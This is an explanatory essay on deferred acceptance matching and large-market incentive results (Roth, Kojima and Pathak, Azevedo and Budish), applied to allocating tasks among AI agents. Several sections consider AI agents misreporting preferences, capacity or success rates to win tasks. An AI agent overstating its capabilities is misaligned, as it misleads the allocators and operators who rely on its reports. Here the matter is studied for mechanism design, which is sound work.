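# Deferred acceptance in large markets and the assignment of tasks to AI agents that may misreport their capabilities

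## What is deferred acceptance, and how could it assign tasks to AI agents?

Deferred acceptance (DA) is a procedure for pairing the members of two groups when each member has a ranking of the other group. Members of one side make proposals, working down their lists. Each member of the other side holds the best proposal so far and rejects the rest, and nothing becomes final until the proposals stop. *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley, 1962) introduced DA as a better way of assigning applicants to colleges. Versions of it now place American doctors in their first hospital jobs and pupils in New York and Boston schools (Roth, 2007, *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*).

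Much of DA's appeal is that it gives participants little reason to lie about their preferences. Economists have proved that in the basic case a participant on the proposing side can never do better than to submit its true ranking, and that in large markets few participants on the other side can do better either. That makes DA a candidate for assigning tasks to AI agents, programs that companies now run which use language models to carry out tasks such as fixing software with little supervision. If the agents belong to different owners, the allocator may have to rely on what they report about the tasks they want, how well they would do them and how many they can take, and any of these reports could be false. No published study appears to have tested whether the results about honest ranking hold in that setting, so an answer has to combine theorems about students and hospitals with separate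 experiments on language models.

### The procedure, step by step

Suppose that each agent takes one task and each task needs one agent. Every agent submits a preference report, which is a list of the tasks it would accept, best first. For every task the allocator keeps a ranking of the agents. A task has no wishes of its own, so when matching theorists write that a task "prefers" an agent or "proposes" to one, they mean that the allocator acts on that ranking. In agent-proposing DA:

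1. Each agent proposes to the task at the top of its list. Each task holds the highest-ranked acceptable agent among its proposers and rejects the others.
2. Each rejected agent proposes to the next task on its list. Each task compares the newcomers with the agent it already holds, keeps the best and rejects the rest, including the earlier holder if someone better has arrived.
3. This repeats until no rejected agent has a task left to try. Only then do the held proposals become assignments.

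No agent proposes to the same task twice, so the process must end. Gale and Shapley showed that with n agents and n tasks, it takes at most n² − 2n + 2 rounds. Task-proposing DA is the same procedure with the roles reversed. The allocator proposes each task to agents in the order the task ranks them, and the agents hold or reject the proposals.

The result is a stable matching, meaning that no agent or task has an unacceptable partner, and no agent and task both prefer each other to what they have. If an agent prefers task x to its final task, it must have already proposed to x, because agents propose in order of preference. Task x rejected it for an agent ranked higher, and tasks only replace an agent with one ranked higher, so x prefers its final agent to the one it rejected.

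A market can have several stable matchings, and the one DA produces depends on which side proposes. Gale and Shapley proved that every proposer does at least as well under DA as in any other stable matching. To see why, suppose agents propose and a task rejects an agent it could have had in a stable matching, and consider the first such rejection. Call the agent the task keeps instead the rival. The rival prefers this task to any other it could get in a stable matching, because every task it likes more has already rejected it, and none of those tasks could be matched with it in a stable matching. In any matching that gave the task to the rejected agent, the rival and the task would therefore prefer each other to their assigned partners, so the matching would not be stable. This contradicts the assumption, so no such rejection can occur. By contrast, each participant on the receiving side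 gets its worst partner among all stable matchings.

### Two agents and two tasks

The smallest interesting case has agents A and B and tasks x and y, with tastes that point in opposite directions.

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | x | y |
| Agent B | y | x |
| Task x | B | A |
| Task y | A | B |

When the agents propose, A proposes to x and B proposes to y. Each task receives one proposal and holds it, so the procedure stops after one round. Both agents get their favourite task, and both tasks get the agent they rank second. When the tasks propose, x proposes to B and y proposes to A. The procedure again stops after one round, but each task now gets its first choice and each agent gets its second. Both matchings are stable because in each, one side already has its first choices, so no agent and task would both prefer each other to their current matches.

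Now let A lie in the task-proposing version by listing only x, as if y were unacceptable.

1. Task x proposes to B, which holds it. Task y proposes to A, which rejects it.
2. Task y proposes to B. B ranks y above x, so it keeps y and rejects x.
3. Task x proposes to A, the only agent left on its list. A holds x, and the procedure stops.

A got its first choice instead of its second by cutting the bottom off its list, which is called truncation. When A refused y, it set off a rejection chain, a series of new proposals and rejections that passed through B and ended with a better offer to A. B also gained, without lying. The tasks are worse off because each now has the agent it ranks second.

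Truncation is risky unless A knows the other lists. If B had ranked x above y, B would have rejected y's proposal, the chain of proposals would have ended there, and A would have been left with no task, whereas an honest list would have given it y. But Roth notes that any participant who gets less than its best stable partner can obtain that partner by truncating its list at the right point, provided the others are truthful. In a one-to-one market, how much a participant can gain by lying therefore depends on how much the stable matchings differ.

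### When honesty is the best policy

A mechanism is strategy-proof for a participant if that participant cannot do better by misreporting its preferences, whatever the others report. Agent-proposing DA is strategy-proof for agents that take one task each. Dubins and Freedman (*Machiavelli and the Gale-Shapley Algorithm*, 1981) and Roth (*The Economics of Matching*, 1982) proved this independently.

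Their argument applies directly to agents and tasks. The order in which agents propose does not affect the final matching, so we can assume the would-be liar waits to propose until all the others have settled. If there are as many agents as tasks, exactly one task then has no proposal, and the procedure ends when that task receives one. The crucial lemma is that every rejection and new proposal set off by a list of the liar's proposals will also happen, sooner or later, if the liar makes the same proposals plus others. This is because a task's agent is only ever replaced by one ranked higher for that task, so an agent that loses its place against weak competition also loses it against stronger competition.

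Suppose the liar would get its fifth choice by being honest but could get its third with some false list. With the honest list, its top four choices all reject it, and the last empty task is still empty after the fourth rejection. If the false list names only tasks that the liar actually likes at least as much as its third choice, they are all among those four. By the lemma, everything the false list causes has also happened by that point with the honest list, including the proposal that fills the last empty task. This is a contradiction, because that task was still empty. If the false list also names tasks that the liar likes less than its third choice, we can remove them. By the same argument, the third choice rejects the liar under the shortened list, and by the lemma it also does so under the original list.

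The guarantee applies to a proposer who lies alone. Dubins and Freedman also showed that a group of colluding proposers cannot all get strictly better partners, though David Gale gave them an example in which one member's lie helps another member and leaves the liar no worse off.

Roth proved in the 1982 paper that no mechanism that always produces a stable matching can extend the guarantee to both sides. The two-by-two example shows why. It has only two stable matchings, and any stable mechanism must pick one of them. If it picks the one the tasks prefer, A can list only x, which makes the agents' favourite the only stable matching for the submitted lists, so the mechanism has to switch to it. If it picks the one the agents prefer, the allocator can strike A from x's ranking and force the opposite switch. Roth's original proof used three participants on each side and required everyone to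 be matched, so the liar there reorders a list instead of shortening it.

Receivers never gain by misstating their first choice, and A's false list still had x at the top. Without the requirement of stability, the agents could choose in a fixed order, each taking the best task left, and none would have a reason to lie. The resulting assignment is efficient for the participants, meaning that no change could help one of them without hurting another. But an early chooser can take a task that a better-suited agent wanted, which stability rules out.

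### Agents that take several tasks

The result is weaker when an agent can take several tasks, as AI agents often can by working through a queue or running several copies of themselves. *The College Admissions Problem Is Not Equivalent to the Marriage Problem* (Roth, 1985) showed this with a counterexample. Specialists had for a time assumed that capacity made no difference, and usually treated a college with ten places as ten colleges with one place each. Roth himself had made an incautious remark to that effect, as had Dubins and Freedman, and the paper corrected both. In the counterexample, restated in terms of tasks, agent C takes two tasks and agents D and E take one each.

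| | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Agent C (two tasks) | p, q, r, s |
| Agent D | p, q, r, s |
| Agent E | r, p, q, s |
| Task p | E, C, D |
| Task q | D, C, E |
| Task r | C, E, D |
| Task s | C, D, E |

When the agents propose honestly, C proposes to tasks p and q, D to p, and E to r. Task p keeps C and rejects D. D then proposes to q and displaces C there. C proposes to r and displaces E, and E proposes to p and displaces C. Finally, C proposes to s, so it ends with r and s, its third and fourth choices.

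If C had listed only q and s, no two agents would have proposed to the same task. C would have kept q and s, its second and fourth choices, which is better than what it got with its honest list. The honest list hurt C because its proposal to p led D to propose to q, and D then took q from C. An agent with room for only one task never competes against itself in this way.

In this example, only one matching is stable when C is honest, and only one is stable when C lies. Every stable mechanism therefore gives the same outcome in each case, so letting the tasks propose would not help. Participants who can take only one partner keep their guarantee when they propose, even if the other side has many places. So when agents propose, an agent that takes a single task can safely rank tasks honestly, even if each task needs a team.

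The table sets out where an agent stands when each task needs one agent.

| Who proposes | Tasks per agent | Is the agent's truthful ranking optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | One | Yes, exactly, in a market of any size |
| Agents | Several | Not always; a large-market argument may need extra assumptions |
| Tasks | One | Not always; needs a large-market argument |
| Tasks | Several | Not always; needs a large-market argument |

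The large-market argument in the last two rows comes from Kojima and Pathak (2009). In *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets*, they showed that, under certain conditions, the share of receivers who can gain by misreporting shrinks towards zero as the market grows. They cover the case where the side with single places proposes, and they warn that more assumptions may be necessary when participants with several places propose. The usual advice to let the agents propose therefore has much less support when each agent can take several tasks.

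### Preferences, capabilities and capacity

An allocator running DA with AI agents could ask each agent for three kinds of information, and the theorems above concern only one kind.

The preference report is the agent's own ranking of tasks. A language model doesn't need desires to have such a ranking, which might reflect its operator's profit on each task or instructions about what kind of work to seek. The ranking sets the order of the agent's proposals in agent-proposing DA, and it determines which proposals the agent holds or rejects in task-proposing DA.

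A capability report states how well an agent would do a task, for example as a probability of success. The allocator uses it to rank agents for that task, and it doesn't change the agent's own preference list. Suppose agents A and B both truly prefer task x to task y, and the allocator ranks agents by their stated success rates. A states 70 per cent for x and B states 80. Both propose to x, which holds B and rejects A, so A proposes to y. If A had stated 90 per cent, x would have held A and rejected B, even though A's preference report was the same and honest in both cases. The theorem for proposers compares preference lists while the rankings on the other side stay fixed, so it doesn't cover capability claims that change those rankings. An agent that wants x therefore has a reason to overstate its success rate.

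This gap was less serious for colleges, because Gale and Shapley's admissions office evaluates applicants' qualifications itself before ranking them. Roth argued in 1982 that under a student-optimal procedure only the colleges have reason to misrepresent their preferences, and that they have less room to lie undetected when they rank by grades or exam scores. An allocator with good test results for every agent would be in a similar position. An allocator that relies on the agents' own claims lets the proposing side determine part of the receiving side's rankings, and neither proof covers that case.

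The capacity report is a number that sets how many proposals an agent can have outstanding at once, or how many it can hold when the tasks propose. There is no general guarantee that reporting this number honestly is optimal either. Roth cites a 1997 theorem by the economist Tayfun Sönmez that no stable mechanism makes it always optimal for a college to reveal its true number of places.

When agents can take several tasks, the standard results also assume that losing one task does not make an agent want to give up another, a condition economists call substitutability. An agent that wants to write a program only if it also gets to write the tests would violate this condition. *Stable Task Allocation in Multi-Agent Systems with Lexicographic Preferences* (2025), a theoretical paper, finds that when substitutability holds, existing stable-matching algorithms can be adapted to allocate bundles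 of tasks efficiently.

### How AI agents get their tasks in 2026

Most current systems do not use a market to assign tasks. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026), a benchmark of how well models predict their own success and costs, describes the usual arrangement as hierarchical, with a central controller that splits up the work, assigns the pieces and deals with failures. Commercial coding agents also work this way.

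*WorkflowOps* (2026) describes such a controller, usually called an orchestrator. A language model breaks a job into three to seven subtasks and describes the capability each one requires. Software then converts these descriptions, and those of the available agents, into lists of 384 numbers that represent their meaning, and looks for the closest match for each subtask. If even the best match is poor, a language model can check whether any existing agent is adequate. With 5 subtasks and 35 agents, this replaces 175 calls to a language model with about five quick comparisons and one call. In *MonoScale* (2026), the coordinator instead consults notes on what each agent does best and what to avoid giving it. Both designs depend on information about agents' capabilities, and if an agent's owner writes its description, that description is effectively a capability report.

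Routers only choose which model should handle an incoming request. Auctions for assigning tasks to AI agents are still experimental. *Agent Exchange* (2025) proposes an exchange where groups of agents bid for users' tasks in real time, and Fradkin and Krishnan simulate auctions with bids based on the models' own forecasts.

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of anyone using DA to assign live work to AI agents. The closest example is a research experiment, *Islands of Stability* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which matches language models to tasks on a routing benchmark by running the Gale–Shapley procedure on estimated rankings. False reports are not a problem in this set-up because the models submit nothing, and the system learns the rankings from noisy pairwise comparisons. The experiment also assumes that a model ranks a task exactly as highly as the task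 ranks the model, so there is only one stable matching whichever side proposes, unlike in the conflict between A and B above. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) does have language models submit rankings under DA, but the models stand in for people in simulated job markets, school admissions and the allocation of nursery places.

Use among people is well past this stage. The US Army has tested DA in a randomised trial covering more than 100 separate markets for officers' postings, described in NBER's *An Experimental Evaluation of a Matching Market Mechanism*. But a study of another large organisation suggests why an allocator of AI agents might hesitate to use it. In *Stable Matching on the Job?*, Cowgill, Montagnes, Perkowski and colleagues (2024) found that assignments dictated by the firm were worth 33 per cent more than random ones, by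 the firm's own preferred measure of quality, while those made by DA were worth only 5 per cent more. DA serves the participants' wishes, which matter when they are human employees who can quit or slack off if they dislike their posting. A company that owns all its agents faces little of that risk and can simply assign work where it expects the best result. The case for DA is stronger when the agents belong to outside operators, who can turn work down and who know things about their agents' costs and abilities that the allocator does not.

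## Why does truthful ranking become nearly optimal in large markets?

Evidence that truthful ranking is nearly optimal in large markets came before the theorems. The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), the clearing house that places new American doctors in hospital training programmes, went through a crisis of confidence in the 1990s. Roth and Peranson (1999) described their new design for it in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*. The new design has applicants propose to programmes, rather than the reverse. This change removes almost all of the applicants' reasons to lie but leaves the programmes with some. Even so, under one per cent of the 3,000 to 4,000 programmes that took part each year could have gained from lying.

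Hospital programmes are a useful guide here because, like AI agents under task-proposing DA, they receive proposals, and many have several places to fill.

### Counting the programmes that could gain

Roth and Peranson had the submitted lists for 1987 and for 1993 to 1996. Testing every possible lie for every programme would have taken too much computing, so they looked for an upper limit on the number of programmes that could gain by lying. They cut each programme's list just above the lowest-ranked doctor it had received, reran the match and noted which programmes did better. To exclude those that had gained only from other programmes' cuts, they restored the lists of the programmes that had not improved and reran the match, repeating this until the number of improvers stopped falling. With applicants proposing, between 18 and 36 programmes a year remained. A further check lowered the limit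 for 1995 from 36 to 22. A similar experiment, in which programmes understated their number of places, left between 8 and 32 a year.

The search used the lists that hospitals had submitted, so if the hospitals had already lied as profitably as they could, it would find few further profitable lies. Roth and Peranson therefore built artificial markets in which they knew everyone's true preferences. Each market had n applicants and n programmes with one place each, all with random rankings, and each applicant listed only k programmes. With n around 100 and k = 10, about 2 per cent of applicants would get a different job if programmes proposed instead of applicants. With n above 10,000 and k = 15, about the length of a real applicant's list, the share was below 0.1 per cent. In a one-to-one market, a participant can gain from a lie only if it has more than one stable partner, so the share of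 programmes that could gain is just as small.

Truthful ranking becomes nearly optimal when the market is large and applicants' lists are short. When every applicant ranked every programme, the share of applicants with more than one stable partner rose as the market grew, and passed 90 per cent by n = 1,000. Real applicants list few programmes because they can attend only a limited number of interviews. Roth and Peranson saw that short lists mattered but had no proof of why, and left that as an open problem.

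### From simulations to theorems

Immorlica and Mahdian (2005), in *Marriage, Honesty, and Stability*, answered this question for markets where everyone takes one partner. In their model, each receiver ranks all the proposers, in any order. Each proposer lists k receivers, drawn at random from a distribution that can make some receivers much more popular than others. They proved that if k stays fixed while the market grows, the share of receivers with more than one stable partner shrinks to zero.

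If all receivers are equally popular, the expected number with more than one stable partner is at most e^(k+1) + k², however large the market gets. For k = 5 that is about 428, or at most 4.3 per cent of a market with 10,000 on each side. For k = 15 it is almost nine million, far more than the number of participants in the NRMP, so the bound is no help there. The number in the simulations is far lower, so in practice they are a better guide to the size of the effect than the theorem, which mainly shows its direction.

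Hospitals and colleges usually have several places, and then it is no longer enough to count stable partners. Agent C in the earlier example gained from a false list even though there was only one stable matching. Kojima and Pathak extended the result to such markets. They write about colleges, which may have several places, and students, who take one place each and make the proposals. They call a growing sequence of markets "regular" if it meets four conditions:

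1. Each student's list has the same fixed length k, however many colleges there are.
2. There is a fixed maximum number of places per college.
3. The number of students grows no faster than in proportion to the number of colleges.
4. Every college would rather take any student than leave a place empty.

Colleges can otherwise rank students however they like. Students draw their lists independently from the same popularity distribution, skipping any college they have already drawn. The limit on list length can be loosened a little, since the proof still works if lists grow more slowly than the logarithm of the number of colleges.

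In a regular sequence, the expected share of colleges that could gain by misreporting goes to zero as the number of colleges grows, provided everyone else is truthful (Theorem 1). This holds for false rankings, understated capacity and any mixture of the two. The standard is strict because it counts every college that could gain if it knew every list in the market. A real college would know much less and would often choose a misreport that didn't help it.

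### What a successful lie has to do

The proof first reduces the number of lies to consider. Kojima and Pathak use an example with two colleges, here called Ash and Birch, and five students.

| | Places | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Birch | 1 | 3, 2, 1, 4, 5 |
| Student 1 | | Birch, Ash |
| Students 2, 3, 4 and 5 | | Ash, Birch |

If everyone is honest, Ash gets students 2, 3 and 4, Birch gets student 1, and student 5 gets nothing. Ash would have liked student 1. It can report 975 combinations of ranking and capacity, but it only needs to consider the 32 that are truthful except that they may leave students off its list. Kojima and Pathak proved that, under every stable mechanism, a college can do at least as well by dropping acceptable students from its true list as by making any other false report. Intuitively, reordering the list or understating capacity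 helps only by making the college reject a student it would otherwise have kept, and dropping that student from the list has the same effect.

Suppose Ash drops student 3. Student 3 then proposes to Birch, which prefers student 3 to student 1 and so rejects student 1. Student 1 then proposes to Ash, and Ash has swapped its third choice for its first. This is a rejection chain that returns to the college that started it. If Ash drops student 4 instead, student 4 proposes to Birch and is rejected. The chain ends there, and Ash has lost student 4 without getting anyone better.

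Ash had to remove a name from the middle of its list because, with three places, it cannot get students 1, 2 and 4 by truncation, which means cutting names only from the bottom. A college with one place never needs to remove a name from the middle, because truncation works just as well.

Suppose a college rejects some of the students it holds in the honest matching. Those students propose to other colleges, which may reject students in turn, and so on in a chain. Kojima and Pathak showed that if no such chain ends in a new proposal to the first college, whichever students it rejects, then no way of dropping students can help it. A college with q places holds at most q students, so there are at most 2^q sets of rejections to check, however large the market is.

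In a large market with short lists, a chain of rejections is unlikely to return to the college that lied. The chain continues as long as each rejected student proposes to a full college, which must then reject someone, and it stops when a student proposes to a college with a free place. Many colleges in such a market have free places, so a rejected student is much more likely to propose to one of them than to the college that lied. Kojima and Pathak call this "vanishing market power".

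The argument uses all four conditions. Short lists and a limited number of students ensure that some places stay free. The cap on places keeps the number of possible rejections small. Because colleges accept anyone, a free place always stops the chain.

### A rough model of the chain

A simplified model makes the effect of size easier to see. It is not part of Kojima and Pathak's proof. Suppose each new proposal in the chain reaches a college with a free place with probability f, and reaches the liar with probability 1/n, where n is the number of colleges. Otherwise it causes another rejection and another proposal. If R is the probability that the chain gets back to the liar, then

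R = 1/n + (1 − f − 1/n)R, which gives R = 1/(1 + fn).

| Number of colleges | R if 30% of proposals find a free place | R if 3% do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 77% |
| 100 | 3.2% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.33% | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.33% |

The protection depends only on the product fn, which is the number of colleges with free places if all colleges are equally popular. Adding participants therefore doesn't make a market safer unless it also increases that number. If the share of colleges with free places is a tenth as large, the market has to be ten times as large to be equally safe.

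The model also shows why Immorlica and Mahdian's limit doesn't depend on the size of the market. The expected number of colleges whose chains would return is n/(1 + fn), which is always less than 1/f. With f = 0.3, the expected number is between three and four, whether the market has a hundred colleges or a million. Suppose n students each list k of n equally popular colleges. The chance that nobody lists a particular college is about e^(−k), so f is at least that large and 1/f is at most about e^k, which is roughly the form of their limit. This limit is much higher than necessary when lists are long, because many colleges also stay empty when the students who listed them get places they prefer.

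The model exaggerates the danger because a returning chain only helps if it brings a student the college prefers to the one it gave up, and because a chain can also end when a student reaches the bottom of their list. But the general pattern agrees with simulations. Ankile, Krange and Yagi (2019), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Large, Two-Sided Matching Markets*, found that the share of receivers with a profitable truncation fell fastest as the market grew from about 10 to about 100 on each side, and that longer lists raised this share. In the extreme case, where both sides are equal in number and everybody ranks everybody, no place stays free, so f is zero and in the model every chain returns, which is close to the 90 per cent that Roth and Peranson saw.

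### The few who can still gain

So far every college has had the same chance of receiving a proposal. If a college instead attracts a share p of proposals, and the colleges with free places together attract a share F, the probability of return becomes p/(p + F). This is tiny for an unpopular college, but for one that attracts a third of all proposals it stays large however many other colleges join the market.

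Theorem 1 still holds in that case because there can only be a few such colleges. For example, no more than twenty can each attract over 5 per cent of proposals. The theorem is about the average college, and the average incentive to misreport can go to zero even if the incentive for those few colleges stays the same.

Kojima and Pathak give an example with n students and n colleges with one place each. Two of the colleges, Oak and Elm, each have a popularity of 1/3, and the other n − 2 colleges share the remaining third equally. Oak ranks student t first and student s second, and Elm ranks s first and t second.

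The chance that s lists Oak first is 1/3. Elm then comes second with probability (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2, since Oak is out of the draw. So s lists Oak and then Elm with probability 1/6. By the same reasoning, t lists Elm and then Oak with probability 1/6, and both happen with probability 1/36. In that case honest reports give s to Oak and t to Elm, but Oak can get t instead by listing only t, just as agent A got task x in the earlier example. The 1/36 does not depend on n, so this case is just as likely in a large market.

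Oak has to submit its list before it sees what the students want, so it also has to consider what happens in the other 35 cases out of 36. Listing only t would be too risky, but Oak can more safely drop only s. Suppose it values t at 1 and every other student at about 0.5. In a large market, many other students want to go to Oak, so it can fill the place with one of them and lose almost nothing. It gains 0.5 with probability 1/36, so its expected gain is about 1/72, or 0.014, in a market of any size.

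In an ε-Nash equilibrium, nobody can raise their expected payoff by more than a small amount ε by changing only their own behaviour. With these values, universal honesty is not an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε below 0.014, even in a very large market.

The example also contradicts two conclusions that Immorlica and Mahdian drew from their theorem. They concluded that any given participant's probability of having a profitable lie vanishes as the market grows, and that honesty by everyone is an approximate equilibrium in a large enough market. They inferred both from the result that few participants can gain, but when popularity is very unequal, a particular participant such as Oak can still have a substantial chance of gaining. Their main theorem is unaffected, because Oak and Elm are only two colleges out of n.

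### Thick markets

To get honesty from everyone, Kojima and Pathak add a condition they call sufficient thickness. A simple version takes a fixed fraction of the colleges, say the top half by popularity, and requires the most popular college to be at most T times as popular as the least popular college in that group, where T stays the same as the market grows. In the example with Oak and Elm, each of the two is n − 2 times as popular as any other college, so no fixed T works as n grows.

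Their general condition concerns the places that could stop a chain. The market is sufficiently thick if, for some T, the expected number of colleges meeting two criteria grows without limit: the college is at least 1/T as popular as the most popular one, and it has more places than students who listed it. This is always true in a regular market if all colleges are equally popular.

By Theorem 2, if a sequence of markets is regular and sufficiently thick, then for any ε there is a market size beyond which truthful reporting by every college is an ε-Nash equilibrium. The proof is almost the same as before, but the chance of a returning chain is now small for Oak as well as for an obscure college. In the rough model, if V colleges meet the condition, F is at least V/T times the popularity of the top college, and the probability of return is at most 1/(1 + V/T). With T = 10, this bound is about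 1 per cent when V = 1,000 but 50 per cent when V = 10, so a few popular free places are not enough to make a return unlikely.

The theorem assumes that colleges know how popular each college is and how the other colleges rank students, but not which lists the students will submit. It also assumes that students are honest, which is reasonable since they have nothing to gain by lying, and that there is a limit to how much any college can value any student. Without that limit, a one-in-a-million chance of a returning chain could still be worth lying for if the student at the end of it were valuable enough. In an appendix, Kojima and Pathak extend the result to colleges that are unsure of each other's rankings and to students whose tastes differ by group, for example by where they live. They also give conditions under which coalitions of colleges have little to gain by lying.

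Kojima and Pathak point out that a market can grow forever without becoming thick if every new college is one that hardly anyone wants. Thickness is a property of a growing sequence of markets, so no single market strictly has it or lacks it. For a single market, one can instead count the free places that a rejected proposer would plausibly try next.

### Three meanings of "approximately strategy-proof"

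Theorems 1 and 2 use different standards of approximate honesty. A third common standard is strategy-proofness in the large (SP-L), which Azevedo and Budish (2017) propose in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*. It can be applied to auctions and school places as well as to matching.

| Standard | What becomes small | What the others report |
|---|---|---|
| Share who can gain (Theorem 1) | The fraction of receivers with any profitable lie, even if they know all the lists | The truth |
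| ε-Nash equilibrium (Theorem 2) | Every receiver's expected gain from lying | The truth |
| SP-L | Every participant's expected gain from lying | Anything, if the reports are independent draws from one distribution that includes every possible report |

Formally, let t be a participant's true type, which determines its preferences, and let t′ be any false report. Let m be the distribution from which the other participants' reports come, and let φⁿ(t, m) be the lottery over outcomes that a participant who reports t faces in a market of size n. A mechanism is SP-L if, for every such m that gives every type some probability, and for every ε above zero, there is a market size beyond which

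u_t[φⁿ(t, m)] ≥ u_t[φⁿ(t′, m)] − ε

for all t and t′, where u_t is the utility of a participant of type t.

Under the ε-Nash standard, honesty is nearly optimal if the others are honest. Under SP-L, it is nearly optimal for every distribution of the others' reports, even if they lie systematically, as long as their reports are independent random draws. A participant therefore doesn't need to predict whether the others will be honest. It also doesn't need to know which of several distributions the reports come from, because if honesty is nearly optimal for each of them, it is nearly optimal for someone unsure which is the true one.

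SP-L is weaker than requiring honesty to be nearly optimal against every possible set of lists. DA fails that stronger requirement because, in a market of any size, some sets of lists recreate the two-agent example. Such cases don't violate SP-L if a participant would have to know the exact lists to exploit them.

Azevedo and Budish compare this to how small traders treat prices. A buyer of wheat takes the market price as given because one order is too small to move it. Matching has cutoffs instead of prices, where a cutoff is how desirable a participant must be to obtain a particular partner. If one report has almost no effect on the cutoffs, a participant does best to state its true preferences and take the best partner the cutoffs allow. Azevedo and Budish classify DA as exactly strategy-proof for the proposing side and SP-L for the receiving side.

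Some mechanisms don't improve with size like this. Boston used to assign school places by a procedure in which schools accepted pupils permanently in each round. A pupil who lists a popular school first and fails to get in may find the second choice already full. Parents can therefore gain by leaving out a popular school, and they only need to know roughly how popular it is. This remains true with more schools and pupils, and Azevedo and Budish class the procedure as manipulable in the large. They also cite evidence that Boston parents misreported their preferences. DA is safer in a large market because a rejected proposer can still displace someone at its next choice.

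The classification of DA as SP-L rests on two assumptions. One is that there is a fixed, finite number of types. As the market grows, it gains more participants of the same types, and the number of possible rankings of partners stays finite. Azevedo and Budish call this an important limitation for matching models. This assumption probably also explains why their classification doesn't conflict with the example of Oak and Elm. As the number of colleges of each type grows, no single college can keep a third of the market.

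The other assumption is that values are private. In their model, a participant's utility depends only on its own type and the outcome it receives, not on what the other participants know. A hospital does not have private values if it would think less of an applicant after learning that other hospitals had ranked the applicant low. The whole framework, including the definition of SP-L, assumes private values. In an earlier draft of the paper, Azevedo and Budish (2016) noted one step that needs this assumption in a proof that certain other mechanisms can be converted into SP-L ones. That step requires that participants do not care about each other's true types for their own sake. The note is not about DA specifically, but since their model assumes private values throughout, its results do not show that DA is SP-L without them.

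An allocator can't use any of the three standards to determine whether its own market is large enough. For the class of mechanisms in which Azevedo and Budish place DA, their upper bound on the gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/4), so the market must be sixteen times as large to halve the bound. They concede that such results can rarely settle whether 1,000 participants is a lot, and suggest using data or simulations instead, as Roth and Peranson did for the NRMP. An allocator of AI agents could do the same by generating plausible true rankings for its agents and tasks, running task-proposing DA, and counting the agents that would gain by dropping tasks from their lists.

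## Would a market of AI agents meet the conditions of these results?

The large-market theorems matter most when tasks propose, because agents that propose and take one task each already do best by ranking tasks honestly. Suppose for now that the allocator knows how well every agent would do every task, so that only preference reports can be false. Tasks then correspond to the students in Kojima and Pathak's model, and agents to the colleges. Among other conditions, their theorem requires each task to have a short, randomly drawn list of agents, and each agent to prefer any task to none.

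A market of AI agents could fail these conditions. For example, an operator that pays for computing time will refuse a task that pays less than it costs to do, so a rejection chain won't always end when it reaches an agent with a free place. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, and later work has reached similar conclusions without some of them. The worst problems come from small groups of specialised agents and from tasks that depend on one another.

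### When every task ranks every agent

Interviews keep doctors' lists short, but an allocator can score thousands of agents for a task with little effort, so each task's list could include every agent in the market.

Long preference lists bring back the incentive to lie, as Roth and Peranson's simulations suggested. *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets* (Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno, 2017) summarises the classic results of Pittel (1989) and Knuth, Motwani and Pittel (1990) for n agents and n tasks, each with a random ranking of the whole other side. As n grows, the share of participants with more than one stable partner approaches 100%. The average agent gets a task about n/log n places down its list if the tasks propose, and about log n places down if the agents propose, using natural logarithms. With 1,000 on each side, these are about the agent's 145th and 7th choices.

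Coles and Shorrer (2013), in *Optimal Truncation in Matching Markets*, studied how a receiver should exploit this gap. If the others are truthful, an agent that truncates its list still gets a task as long as one of its stable partners remains on the list. The best of those partners is in about seventh place on average. If its position roughly follows a geometric distribution with that average, an agent that kept only its top 35 tasks out of 1,000 would have less than a 1 per cent chance of getting no task, and would otherwise get one of those 35. Coles and Shorrer proved that the share of the list worth keeping falls to zero as the market grows. They also found equilibria in which all the receivers truncate. Receivers, but not proposers, prefer these to everyone reporting truthfully.

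The allocator could cap the length of the tasks' lists, but some tasks would then go unassigned. Beyhaghi, Saban and Tardos (2017), in *Effect of selfish choices in deferred acceptance with short lists*, use an approximation for large markets with equal numbers on each side. If all receivers are equally good and each proposer lists only one, about 37 per cent of proposers stay unmatched. Solving the equation from that approximation for longer lists gives about 9 per cent with five names and 3 per cent with ten. Potukuchi and Singh (2025), in *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets with Partial Preferences*, found a sharp threshold in list length, below which no stable matching fills every job.

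A cap also gives proposers a reason to be strategic. If customers write the lists for their own tasks, each must decide whether to use a place on a popular agent it will probably not get. In one of Beyhaghi and colleagues' examples, high-quality proposers who are allowed five names each list one top receiver and four lesser ones, but when allowed six they list three of each. An allocator that writes the lists itself avoids this problem, but some tasks still go unassigned.

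### One agent too many

Complete lists do much less harm if the two sides differ in size, even by one participant. The table gives averages from simulations by Ashlagi and colleagues, restated for 1,000 agents that take one task each.

| Number of tasks | Agents' average choice if tasks propose | Agents' average choice if agents propose |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | 155th | 136th |
| 1,000 | 137th | 7th |
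| 1,001 | 7th | 6th |

Which side proposes matters a great deal when there are equal numbers of tasks and agents, but little when there is even one task more or fewer. Ashlagi and colleagues proved that in a large unbalanced market almost everyone has a single stable partner, and that honest reporting by all participants is then an approximate equilibrium under any stable mechanism. This result assumes that each participant knows its own preferences but only the distribution of everyone else's.

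"Unbalanced Random Matching Markets" compares the effect of one extra participant to a market with 100 identical sellers and 100 identical buyers, where any price between the seller's cost and the buyer's value is possible. If one more seller joins, competition pushes the price down to cost. The effect is less direct in a matching market, because an idle agent is attractive to only a few tasks. But those tasks can now do better, which makes their former agents worse off, and the effect spreads from there.

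Rejection chains lead to the same conclusion. Suppose there are 1,050 agents for 1,000 tasks. A rejected task's next proposal then has about a 5 per cent chance of reaching an idle agent, and under the rough model in the previous section the chain has about a 2 per cent chance of returning to the liar. With only one idle agent, that chance would be one half. Most returns don't help the liar, because in a market of 1,000 each agent has already had about seven proposals and kept the best. If there are more tasks than agents, an honest agent already gets a task nearly as good as its best stable partner, so it has little to gain by lying.

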